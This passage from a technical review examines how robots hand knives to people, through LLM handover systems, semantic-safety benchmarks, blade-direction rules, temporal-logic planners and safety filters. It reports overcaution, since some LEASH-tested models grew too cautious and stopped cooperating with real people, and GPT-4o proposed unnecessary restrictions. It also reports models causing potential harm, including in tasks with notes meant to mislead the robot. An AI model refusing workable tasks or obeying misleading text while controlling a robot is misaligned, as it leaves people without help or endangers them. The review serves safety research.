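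The model does have an advantage when every available grip is on the part the person wants. The simple rule then picks a grip at random, often near the middle, while the model usually picks one at the edge of the part, which leaves room for the person's hand.

The system fell from 98% to 79% when it had to identify the parts itself. Knives were among the easier objects. The corrected image program found 97% of their parts, compared with 71% for scissors, and outlined knife parts much more accurately. But each object lay alone on a clear table, and a knife half hidden under a cutting board would be harder.

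More worryingly, the image program mistook a screwdriver's shaft for its handle, and the language model couldn't correct this from the positions and sizes of the parts, so the two labels ended up reversed. If the same thing happened with a knife, the model could correctly conclude that the person should have the handle, but the robot would then hold the real handle and offer the person the blade.

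### The rule that turns the object

In the fifth step, *LLM-Handover* relies on a written rule instead of the language model. Let r be the point where the robot grips the object and h the point where the person is expected to take it. The robot turns the object until the line from r to h points at the person:

(h − r) / |h − r| = d

As before, d is the direction from the robot to the receiver. For a knife gripped by the blade, the line from r to h runs toward the handle, so the robot presents the handle first.

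Suppose instead that the planner finds grips only on the 12 cm handle and the model picks one on the last 3 cm. The centre of that grip is 1.5 cm from the end of the handle, and the middle of the handle is 6 cm from the end. The line from r to h is therefore 4.5 cm long and points toward the blade, so the rule turns the tip toward the cook. The system could still accept this grip because it leaves most of the handle free.

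This follows from the published rule, though Tulbure and colleagues don't report which way their knives pointed. It is a realistic concern because the planner often grips the handle. For screwdrivers, it proposed mainly handle grips.

The rule also doesn't fix the object's rotation about the line from r to h. In the user study, the robot presented a mug with its handle toward the person but its opening facing down. With a knife, the edge could likewise face any direction around that line. The researchers plan to add constraints such as keeping cups upright, which would mean writing down another part of the convention.

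On a real robot arm, the system completed 83% of 75 handovers. These included five for each of 12 kinds of object, among them a knife and scissors, and 15 with unusual tasks such as using a screwdriver as a hammer. The success rate was 93% for the easy objects, which included the knife, and 77% for the harder ones, which included the scissors. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to errors in finding the objects' parts.

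Fourteen people then compared the system with GraspGPT. They had to adjust their hold in 14% of handovers with *LLM-Handover* and 36% with GraspGPT, and 12 of the 14 preferred *LLM-Handover* overall. When the task was driving screws with a screwdriver, nobody had to adjust their hold. The study included no knife or scissors, so it provides no evidence about how people respond when this system hands them a blade.

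*Intent-Handover* does a similar job with newer models, FastVLM and Phi-4-reasoning, both from 2025. In 150 trials, it correctly identified the object and the part to keep free 88% of the time. It then completed 83% of the handovers for which it had the right answer, so the overall success rate was

0.88 × 0.833 ≈ 0.73

When it misidentified a request, it most often chose the wrong object from several that could do the job. A cook who asks for something to open a packet might get a knife when they expected scissors. Zhang and colleagues included a knife and scissors among their 16 objects but do not report a separate success rate for either.

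Unlike *LLM-Handover*, this system predicts a whole receiving hand and aligns the object with it, which fixes the object's roll. It accepts a grip if the object fits the gripper and the gripper approaches outside the person's part of the object. It then favours grips that are far from the predicted hand and approach from the opposite side. None of these conditions distinguishes a sharp edge from a harmless surface.

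### Generating pictures of a hand at work

*Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026) describes GENESIS-Handover, a system from the laboratory that built *LLM-Handover*. The new system replaces the orientation rule in *LLM-Handover* with pictures of people using the object.

The robot photographs the object. GPT-5.3, a language model from early 2026, writes several descriptions of how a right hand might hold it for the task. GPT Image 1, an image generator from 2025, then turns each description into a picture of a hand using the object. Other software reconstructs the hand and object in 3D, with the hand as the reference for scale, and works out how the object sits relative to the hand.

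When the receiver reaches out, the robot compares their hand with the hand in each picture:

D = Σₖ ‖Jₖ − Gₖ‖²

Here Jₖ is the position of a joint in the real hand and Gₖ is the position of the same joint in the pictured hand, both measured from the wrist. The robot selects the picture with the smallest D. It then moves the object to match its placement relative to the hand in the picture, and keeps adjusting as the real hand moves.

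This approach determines the roll of a knife as well as the direction of its handle. In a good picture of someone chopping, the blade extends away from the hand and the edge faces the board, so the robot would try to offer the knife the same way. But the convention comes only from the way people use the knife. The prompts call for realistic and varied grasps but don't mention sharp edges or safety. They always specify a right hand, which may not suit a left-handed cook.

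Tying the knife to the receiver's hand can also magnify errors. Suppose that the cook's hand is expected in the middle of the handle, 26 cm from the tip, and the software misjudges the hand's angle by 20°. The robot would then put the tip in the wrong place by

2 × 26 cm × sin 10° ≈ 9 cm

The researchers checked the pictures by comparing ten for each object with recordings of how people had held it. The pictured hands were realistic for both a knife and scissors.

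| Comparison with recorded hands | Knife | Scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from a pictured grasp to the nearest recorded one | 8.8 mm | 9.0 mm |
| Typical distance from a recorded grasp to the nearest pictured one | 9.2 mm | 10.7 mm |
| Share of the pictured contact area that people also touched | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the area people touched that the pictures covered | 40% | 38% |

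If anyone in the recordings touched the blade, the 100% figures don't show that the pictured fingers stayed off it. The researchers' earlier system, AFT-Handover (2026), also scored 100% on this measure for both objects. It predicts one general area where people hold an object for a task, whereas GENESIS-Handover predicts several specific grasps. GENESIS-Handover still uses AFT-Handover to choose the robot's grip, so the pictures don't determine whether the gripper takes the blade or the handle.

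Across 14 kinds of object, 16 of the 140 reconstructed grasps were unusable. Most failures occurred when the software fitted the real object onto the pictured one, sometimes the wrong way round. Phones, bottles and staplers, which have similar ends, were among the objects reversed. A knife's shape should make this less likely, but reversing a knife would swap its handle and blade.

Twelve people tried both systems on a legged robot with an arm. They received a mug, a ladle, a screwdriver, a hammer and a paintbrush, and used each one immediately. With GENESIS-Handover, 16 of 60 handovers needed no adjustment and 11 needed a big one, compared with 6 and 21 of 60 for AFT-Handover. Ten of the 12 people thought GENESIS-Handover presented objects in a way that suited the task better.

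Ratings of safety and comfort did not differ significantly between the systems. However, the study had only 12 participants and used no blades, so orientation may still affect how safe people feel. The two systems also shared the same motion planning, and few people would feel threatened by a paintbrush handed over at an awkward angle.

The study also found problems that would matter more with a knife. Among participants who used GENESIS-Handover, including some who had not tried the older system, 76% were unsure when the robot would let go. The system has no explicit release strategy. The robot's camera often lost sight of the hand late in the handover. The robot also offered a mug upside down, even with generated pictures of people drinking, because nothing in the system required the mug to be upright.

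### Tests of physical common sense

Handover experiments rarely isolate a model's judgment about danger, so some researchers test that judgment directly. They often call this area semantic safety, which concerns hazards that depend on what the objects are. For example, a robot can lower a phone into a bowl of water without hitting anything and still damage the phone.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of safety questions for models that control robots. It also tested constitutions, written rules of safe behaviour that engineers put at the start of a model's prompt. One automatically generated constitution raised the alignment score from 68.7% to 80.6%. The rules helped even though the models had presumably met most of this common sense in training, but 80.6% is still far too low for a robot that carries knives.

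*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presented a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, and tested it on leading models of about September 2025. As *ARC* (2026) summarises it, the benchmark has three parts. One covers the risk and severity of injuries, another tests whether models stay within the limits of a particular robot's body, and the last uses video in which a danger develops. Models did better with text than with video or action. Smaller models that can run on the robot itself scored lower than large models in data centres.

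A robot handing a knife to a cook must notice from video that the cook's hand is approaching the blade, and it has a fraction of a second to react. A large model may judge the scene better but answer too late.

Google DeepMind has since released robot models that it tests on these benchmarks. Graesser and Xu's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* announced one in April 2026. According to an article by the software vendor Labellerr, also titled *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Google's robotics models beat the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash, from late 2025, by 6% on written scenarios based on real injury reports and by 10% on video scenarios. These figures are gains over another model, so they don't show how often any of the models was right.

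Its successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out on July 30, 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it outperformed version 1.6 and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. They give the scores only in a chart. Google DeepMind (2026) also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. None of these overall results shows how the models would pass a sharp object.

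Despite the good scores, Google DeepMind tells users in its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), not to rely on the model for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That seems to include handing a person a chef's knife.

Some of the behaviour that these tests reward would also prevent a direct handover. Hansen and Xu describe how the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests whether language models obey a rule against any movement within 0.5 m of a person. In Oechsner and colleagues' experiment, people preferred a robot with a chef's knife to stop about 25 cm away. A robot that obeyed the 0.5 m rule would stop too early to bring the handle to the person's hand, though it could put the knife on the counter instead.

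The same benchmark distinguishes several ways of getting a safety rule wrong. Within 1 m of a person, the robot may move at no more than 30% of its top speed. If someone asks it to move at 80%, the model should choose 30%, but it may instead refuse to move, compromise on 50% or ignore the rule. A score based only on whether the robot avoided harm would be the same for choosing 30% and refusing to move.

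Recognising what a person is doing isn't enough either. *SafeGesture* (2026) tested five vision-language models on 4,800 combinations of hand gestures and working situations. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, recognised 98.4% of the gestures but chose the correct safety label for only 53.3% of the items. A raised palm can mean "stop" in one setting and "give me that" in another, and a robot holding a knife has to distinguish between them. Newer models may do better, but the result shows why judgment has to be tested separately from recognition.

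### Letting current models control the robot

In the most recent test, *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models that were current in autumn 2026 chose a robot's actions. They were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, along with Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. The benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a real robot arm. In each trial, the model receives camera images and issues commands, and the researchers record what the arm does.

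Several of the scenes resemble kitchen handovers. For example, the robot has to hand a knife to a person or move a cleaver around someone's arm. The researchers count a dangerous action as harm even if nobody gets hurt, so carrying a knife over a person's hand is a failure.

Another task tests whether the model keeps track of a hazard that may no longer be visible. The person first asks the robot to move a pan that is being heated onto a wooden board, then asks the robot to hand them the pan. A model that processes only the second request might present the handle correctly but give no warning that the pan is hot.

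The six models caused actual or potential harm in 9.06% to 76.92% of trials. The highest rate equals 10 in 13, so it may come from the 13 tasks on the real arm and rest on few trials. The rates also cover many tasks unrelated to handovers, such as carrying drinks near electronics, and some with a written note meant to mislead the robot, so they don't measure how often a model offered someone a blade. Still, even the lowest rate would be unacceptable for a robot that handles knives every day.

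These models can describe the danger of a knife, and GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm without special training. The failures therefore suggest that the models don't reliably apply what they can describe when they are carrying out a task. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) runs similar tests on eight vision-language-action models.

Zhu and colleagues also found that some models became too cautious when a real person was present. These models struggled to work with the person at all, although they had carried out similar tasks smoothly in simulation. Refusing to hand a cook a knife is safer than handing it over blade first, but the cook then has to fetch it. Because the models behaved differently in simulation, simulated handovers can't establish how a model will behave when a real person reaches for the handle.

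## How can the conventions be imposed as explicit rules, and where do the rules fail?

A model that can explain why a blade should point away from people may still have the robot carry a knife over someone's hand. An engineer who doesn't want to depend on the model can write the convention as a formula and have ordinary software check it throughout the motion. The formula is short. The harder parts are getting correct measurements for it and deciding what the robot should do when no motion satisfies it.

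### The blade-direction rule

Let b be an arrow of length one that runs from the handle toward the tip, the reverse of the arrow a in the earlier example. Let v be an arrow of length one from the tip toward the nearest part of anyone's body. The angle between them is

θ = arccos( b · v )

This angle is 0° when the tip points straight at the person and 180° when it points directly away. The rule is

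θ(t) ≥ θ_min at every moment t from pick-up to release

In this example, the engineer sets θ_min to 60°. The positions below are in centimetres from the tip, with the distance toward the cook first and the distance to one side second.

In the first pose, the robot grips the blade and offers the handle, so b = (−1, 0). The nearest body part is the cook's hand at (40, 10), which gives

v = (40, 10) / 41.2 = (0.97, 0.24)

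θ = arccos(−0.97) ≈ 166°

The rule allows this pose. In the second pose, the robot is still turning the knife round, and the blade lies across the cook's front, so b = (0, 1). The cook's elbow is at (15, 20), which gives

v = (15, 20) / 25 = (0.6, 0.8)

θ = arccos(0.8) ≈ 37°

The rule forbids this pose. A robot that checked only the knife's final pose would miss the violation, because the knife can pass through the forbidden pose on its way to an allowed one.

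The software has to check every body part within some distance of the tip, not only the nearest one. If the cook's right hand is on the handle, 26 cm behind the tip, and the left hand is 30 cm in front of the tip, the right hand is nearer. A check of only the nearest part then measures an angle of 180° and misses that the knife points at the left hand.

The rule also doesn't account for the edge. If the edge faces down and a forearm is 5 cm below the middle of the blade, θ is about 153°, so the rule allows the pose. A separate condition has to keep the whole edge a minimum distance from people. The threshold also needs a margin for measurement error. If the camera's estimate of the position of a hand 20 cm from the tip is off by 5 cm, the angle can be wrong by 14°, so the software would have to require 74° to guarantee 60°.

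This rule covers only hazard avoidance. It allows the robot to hand over a knife pointed at the floor or a wall, so the cook may have to turn the knife before using it. A task-oriented handover needs another criterion for choosing among the poses the rule allows.

### Choosing the grasp and the pose

A robot can apply such a rule before its arm moves by listing possible grasps and handover poses, discarding those that break the rule and picking the best of the rest. Vochten, Vanroye and colleagues, in *Specification and Control of Human-Robot Handovers using Constraint-Based Programming*, write the robot's behaviour in each phase as constraints and leave free whatever the object doesn't determine. For instance, a bottle can be at any angle around its long axis, so the arm can use whichever angle is easiest. A knife doesn't have this symmetry because of its edge.

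*R2HandoverSim*, the simulation benchmark, includes a method of this kind called Handover-VA. A neural network divides the object into functional parts, and a fixed rule turns the object so that its handle faces the person. Zhang and colleagues report that the method succeeded in 64.8% of simulated trials with objects that people can take in many orientations, such as bowls. With objects that have a right way round, such as screwdrivers and drills, it succeeded in 39.0%.

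The most common failure with the second group, in 29.0% of trials, was that the arm could not reach the chosen pose without a collision. Zhang and colleagues explain that the rule doesn't account for how the robot's joints move or what they might hit. A rule that allows only one orientation leaves the planner no alternative when the arm can't reach it. An inequality such as θ ≥ 60° would probably cause fewer of these failures because it allows a wide range of orientations.

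### Planning with timed conditions

A planner can also apply rules to the whole motion. Kshirsagar, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman (2019), in *Specifying and Synthesizing Human-Robot Handovers*, wrote the phases of a handover in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold always, or at some point before a deadline. Their condition for bringing the object to the person is

□( e ⇒ ◇[0,t] ( ‖p_l − p_r‖ < ε_p and ‖q_l − q_r‖ < ε_q ) )

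The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some point within t seconds". The signal e starts the handover, p_r and q_r are the gripper's position and orientation, p_l and q_l are their targets, and each ε is a permitted error. Whenever the handover starts, the gripper must be at the handover pose within t seconds. Similar conditions cover picking up the object, releasing it and withdrawing the arm.

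Software turns these conditions into an optimisation problem. It predicts the person's movement, computes the gentlest sequence of commands that meets every condition, carries out the first command and then solves the problem again. In the simulations it did this every 0.2 seconds, typically planning three seconds ahead. If no sequence meets all the conditions, the robot stops.

Kshirsagar and colleagues tested the planner on recorded hand movements from handovers between people. The table shows how often the planner could meet the deadline at two speed limits.

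| Speed limit | Deadline | Handovers that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 s | 14.3% |
| 1 m/s | 2 s | 91.4% |
| 1 m/s | 3 s | 100% |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 s | 2.9% |
| 0.5 m/s | 3 s | 82.9% |
| 0.5 m/s | 4 s | 97.1% |

Before anyone stands near the robot, an engineer can use a table like this to see how much time a safety limit adds. A knife would need even longer deadlines, because the injury limits discussed earlier require lower speeds.

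The simulations covered only the gripper's position. They treated orientation as a fixed offset for each object and left out obstacles, although the paper shows how to add an obstacle condition. The blade rule would fit the same notation:

□( the robot holds the knife ⇒ θ ≥ θ_min )

The optimisation software accepts only linear conditions, however, so an engineer would have to approximate the angle.

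One existing condition would be dangerous with a knife. It requires the robot to open its gripper within a set time once the person and the robot are both holding the object. The software judges whether both are holding it from how the weight is shared or from the positions of the hand and gripper, so a hand on the blade could start the countdown.

*Timing-Specified Controllers with Feedback for Human-Robot Handovers* (Kshirsagar, Ravi and colleagues, 2022) later tested deadlines on a real arm, without the full temporal logic. People set time limits for a robot that handed them vaccine vials, and the robot told them when it couldn't meet a limit. Thirty people compared each of two controllers with a standard one whose speed depends on the distance to the hand. One controller made the smoothest movement that met the deadline, while the other moved close to the hand as fast as possible after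 an optional wait.

In the first set of 18 handovers, the smooth controller failed 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.9 for the standard one. The fast controller failed 1.9 times, compared with 3.0. Two robots can therefore follow the same kind of rule and behave very differently, because the rule doesn't specify the rest of the movement. The fast controller often overshot and pushed the vial into the person's hand. One participant liked this, but it would be alarming if the object were a knife.

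Other groups have since applied temporal logic to drones. *A Signal Temporal Logic Planner for Ergonomic Human–Robot Collaboration* (Silano, Afifi and colleagues, 2023) plans how a drone should bring objects to people working on power lines, with conditions for battery charge, payload and the worker's comfort. *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) continues this work. Earlier, *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) noted that researchers in the field had rarely defined correct behaviour formally.

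### Correcting a learned policy

A learned policy outputs commands without checking them against explicit rules, but a filter can check each command before it reaches the motors. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. The filter works whether a policy or a person is steering the robot.

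The filter measures how far the robot is from breaking a rule with a number h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. Each command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) shrinks to zero as h does. The robot can therefore approach the boundary only more and more slowly, and never crosses it. Brunke and colleagues show the effect of caution by changing α(h) from h² to h²/4.

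Their filter has no blade-direction rule, but one would work in the same way, with h = θ − θ_min in radians. At θ = 90°, the knife is 30° (0.52 radians) from the threshold, so with α(h) = h² the angle may fall by at most

0.52² ≈ 0.27 radians per second, or about 16° per second

At θ = 70°, the limit is less than 2° per second. With the cautious setting, both limits are a quarter as large.

The researchers used GPT-4o to choose which rules applied. For each object in the scene, they asked it whether the robot should avoid holding its load above, under or around that object, and whether it should approach slowly. They also asked whether the robot should avoid rotating its load. When they asked for everything at once, the model found 78% of the correct constraints, and only 29% of those it proposed were correct. When they asked about one pair at a time, it found 99% of the correct constraints,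 and 60% of those it proposed were correct. The remaining errors were mostly unnecessary restrictions, which are less dangerous than omitting necessary ones but could stop the robot from doing its job.

People then steered the arm through 40 movements with each of three setups. In the scene with a knife, balloons and a paper towel, the robot broke a rule 49% of the time without a filter and 31% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the full filter, it never broke a rule with the knife or any other object tested, including a lit candle and a cup of water. The researchers also applied the filter to learned policies for five transport tasks in a kitchen, where it prevented the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave, for example.

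The count of zero violations is limited evidence of safety because it covers only the rules that the system itself set. The knife was tested near balloons rather than people, and nothing in the scenes moved except the object in the gripper. A cook's hand can move in front of the tip while the robot is still, so θ can fall below the threshold without any command for the filter to correct. Brunke and colleagues leave moving surroundings to future work.

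How the filter handles orientation would cause problems in handovers. When an object shouldn't rotate, the filter keeps it close to the orientation it had at pick-up. That suits a full cup, but if the robot picks up a knife with the tip toward the cook, the filter would resist turning the tip away. The filter also applies this rule only as a penalty, because a strict version more often left the robot with no permitted command, so the guarantee that covers position doesn't cover the direction a blade points.

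### Having a language model write the rule

In the filter, the language model chose from a fixed set of constraints. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) had a GPT-4 model from January 2024 write new constraints as short Python programs. If a user asks for a screwdriver with the handle pointing toward them, the model uses supplied building blocks to write functions that score each action from 0 to 1 by how well it suits the request. One building block measures the angle between an object's axis and a given direction, which is close to what the blade rule requires.

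A planner then looks for the actions with the highest product

F₁Q₁ × F₂Q₂ × …

where F is the score from the model's program and Q is a learned estimate of the chance that the action will work. Many earlier systems added such scores instead. The invented numbers below show why multiplying is better when a robot decides where to hold a screwdriver.

| Grasp | Chance it works (Q) | Suits the request (F) | Sum | Product |
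|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Very tip | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Middle of the shaft | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.39 |

The tip scores higher than the shaft under the sum, even though the grasp there will probably fail, but lower under the product. A product can also enforce a strict rule. If the program returns 0 for any action with θ below the threshold, every plan that includes such an action scores 0, however likely the plan is to work.

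Eighteen people, 16 of whom had worked with robots before, took a screwdriver from a real robot arm. In the main comparison, which used a program the researchers had generated in advance, 94% preferred *Text2Interaction* to a planner that considered only whether the robot would succeed. Participants also rated it as more trustworthy and comfortable. When they gave their own instructions, 67% preferred the result to the prepared version.

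Thumm and colleagues also discuss a user who says they don't want the tip of the screwdriver to hit them. The system could choose a controller that guarantees a full stop before any contact and let the tip face the person for most of the motion, turning it away only at the end. It could also choose a controller that allows slow contact and keep the tip facing away throughout. Both are reasonable readings of the request for a screwdriver, but only the second is acceptable for a knife, because a person can cut their hand on a stationary blade.

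The model took an average of 29 seconds to respond, so a cook couldn't change the rule while reaching for the handle. More seriously, the model tends to produce a made-up answer when a request is unlike the examples in its prompt. Given the screwdriver example, it generated sensible functions for handing over an ice cream but not for folding paper into a square. In a separate simulation study, all 45 sets of functions it generated ran without an error, so running the code doesn't show whether it expresses the right rule. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but someone would still need to check a rule about knives before the robot used it.

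### Where the rules fail

A correct rule gives the opposite result if the robot confuses the two ends of the object, as *LLM-Handover* did with a screwdriver. Suppose the robot holds a knife by the end of its handle with the tip pointing at the cook, so that θ is close to 0°. If the software has swapped the labels, it measures from the end of the handle and gets nearly 180°, so the rule allows the most dangerous pose. A filter would also stop the robot from turning the knife round, since it would treat the correct pose as a violation. Reading the rule wouldn't reveal the error, but a second, independent test might, such as checking which end is thin and metallic. If that test disagrees with the labels, the robot should put the knife down.

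**A second person** may be standing behind the robot. Handle-first presentation points the tip away from the cook and back toward the robot, and so toward anyone behind it. The robot can avoid this by pointing the tip at the floor. Suppose a child's head is 100 cm away horizontally and 40 cm lower than the tip. The angle is then

θ = arctan(100 / 40) ≈ 68°

which passes a threshold of 60° but not one of 90°. A stricter threshold is therefore not always safer, because it can rule out the pose that protects everyone. The rule also covers only people the robot can detect, and cameras that face the cook may not show the child.

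**An object with no handle** leaves b undefined. Software that uses the object's longest axis instead would still calculate an angle for a piece of broken glass, and could approve a pose with a sharp edge toward the cook. If the robot can't identify a safe part to offer, it should treat the rule as violated and use a container or an indirect handover. Some objects with handles, such as the soldering iron discussed earlier, also need exceptions to handle-first presentation. A robot that feeds someone has to bring the fork's tines toward their mouth, which the blade rule would forbid.

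**A receiver who can use only one hand** can't steady the knife with the other while adjusting their grip, so the robot has to angle the handle so that this hand can take it. A rule that the handle must point straight at the person doesn't allow this, but the blade rule does, since the handle can point well to one side while the tip stays away from the body. According to Tulbure and colleagues, Ardón and colleagues' method chooses a handover based on the receiver's mobility, the task and the parts of the object. If the receiver's only usable hand is already holding something, the robot should put the knife down within reach.

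**No motion may satisfy every rule.** Suppose the robot has to carry the knife 100 cm within 3 seconds without exceeding 17 cm/s, the speed calculated earlier for a hand that can't move away. The journey takes

100 / 17 ≈ 5.9 s

so the robot has to break one of the rules. The systems described here deal with such conflicts in different ways. Kshirsagar's planner stops the robot, Brunke's filter allows some rotation, and *Text2Interaction* abandons the full plan and searches for one action at a time. An engineer should decide in advance which rules the robot may relax. Deadlines should give way first, and the blade rule shouldn't give way at all. Since even a stationary blade can cut someone, the robot should also plan a way to withdraw before each movement, and the withdrawal has to obey the blade rule too.

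### Rules or learning?

The main argument for explicit rules is that people can inspect them and that they apply in situations nobody recorded. If a robot hands a cook a knife five times a day and its learned policy presents the knife correctly 99.9% of the time, the cook can expect about two bad handovers a year. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 handovers in a row without a failure, far more than in any robot experiment described here. But an engineer can check the formula for θ at every angle in a few seconds.

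The formula depends on software that finds the tip and the people. This software is usually learned as well, so it needs the same 3,000 tests. The formula still has an advantage, because researchers can use thousands of photographs to test whether a network finds the tip of a knife, without handing anyone a knife.

The argument for learning the conventions from data is that they have too many exceptions to write down. Someone has to anticipate each exception, such as one for a soldering iron or a fork, and each makes the rules longer and harder to inspect. A learned system needs no list of objects and may handle a new tool sensibly because it resembles a familiar one. But it can learn an exception only if its training data contain it, and few recordings involve sharp objects. A language model can supply missing rules, as one did for Brunke and colleagues, but those rules are only as reliable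 as the model.

*R2HandoverSim* comes closest to a direct comparison. The last column of the table covers all objects, and the other columns cover only objects that have a right way round. The benchmark records only the first failure in each trial, so the two middle columns are recalculated as shares of the trials that reached each check.

| Method | What determines the orientation | Success in simulation | Gripper covered the receiver's part | Robot touched the hand | Success on the real robot |
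|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover-VA | Rule that turns the handle toward the person | 39.0% | 11% | 24% | 60.0% |
| FC-Handover | Gripper placed opposite a predicted hand | 48.8% | 14% | 14% | 63.3% |
| *ContactHandover* | Predicted contacts and collision cost | 55.4% | 7% | 8% | 56.7% |
| *Intent-Handover* | Hand pose generated from language | 66.0% | 5% | 10% | 73.3% |

The handle rule did worst in simulation, but on the real robot it succeeded in 90 of 150 trials, compared with 85 for *ContactHandover*, whose predictions suffered from noisy sensor readings. That difference could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that predicted contacts are better than the rule outside simulation. *Intent-Handover* did best in both settings, though it comes from the same group as the benchmark.

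These results don't settle whether rules or learning work better. All four methods use neural networks, and *Intent-Handover* also relies on written rules. In the original version, Zhang and colleagues calculate the handover position from the receiver's shoulders and reach, and the orientation from the direction of the forearm. Handover-VA may have done badly because its rule ignored the arm's limits, not because the rule was handwritten. The benchmark also didn't measure where any blade pointed, which is what a blade rule should improve.

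For knives, it makes sense to divide the work between learning and written rules. Learning is better suited to finding the parts of an object, predicting the receiver's hand and choosing a comfortable pose, because nobody can write good formulas for these. A written rule should override learning on the direction of the blade, which is simple geometry and dangerous to get wrong. *Text2Interaction* already combines learned estimates of success with written preferences and a separate safety controller. Rules can also improve the data that policies learn from. When people steered Brunke's robot to record demonstrations, the filter cut the share of time spent violating rules from 5% to zero, and they completed 132 tasks an hour instead of 120.

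A filter at the end of the process can't correct every earlier choice. If a learned policy picks up the knife with the gripper covering the whole handle, the filter can still stop the blade from pointing at the cook, but the robot can't offer the handle however it turns its wrist. The robot therefore also needs a rule for choosing its grasp, and it has to be able to put the knife down and pick it up again by the blade.
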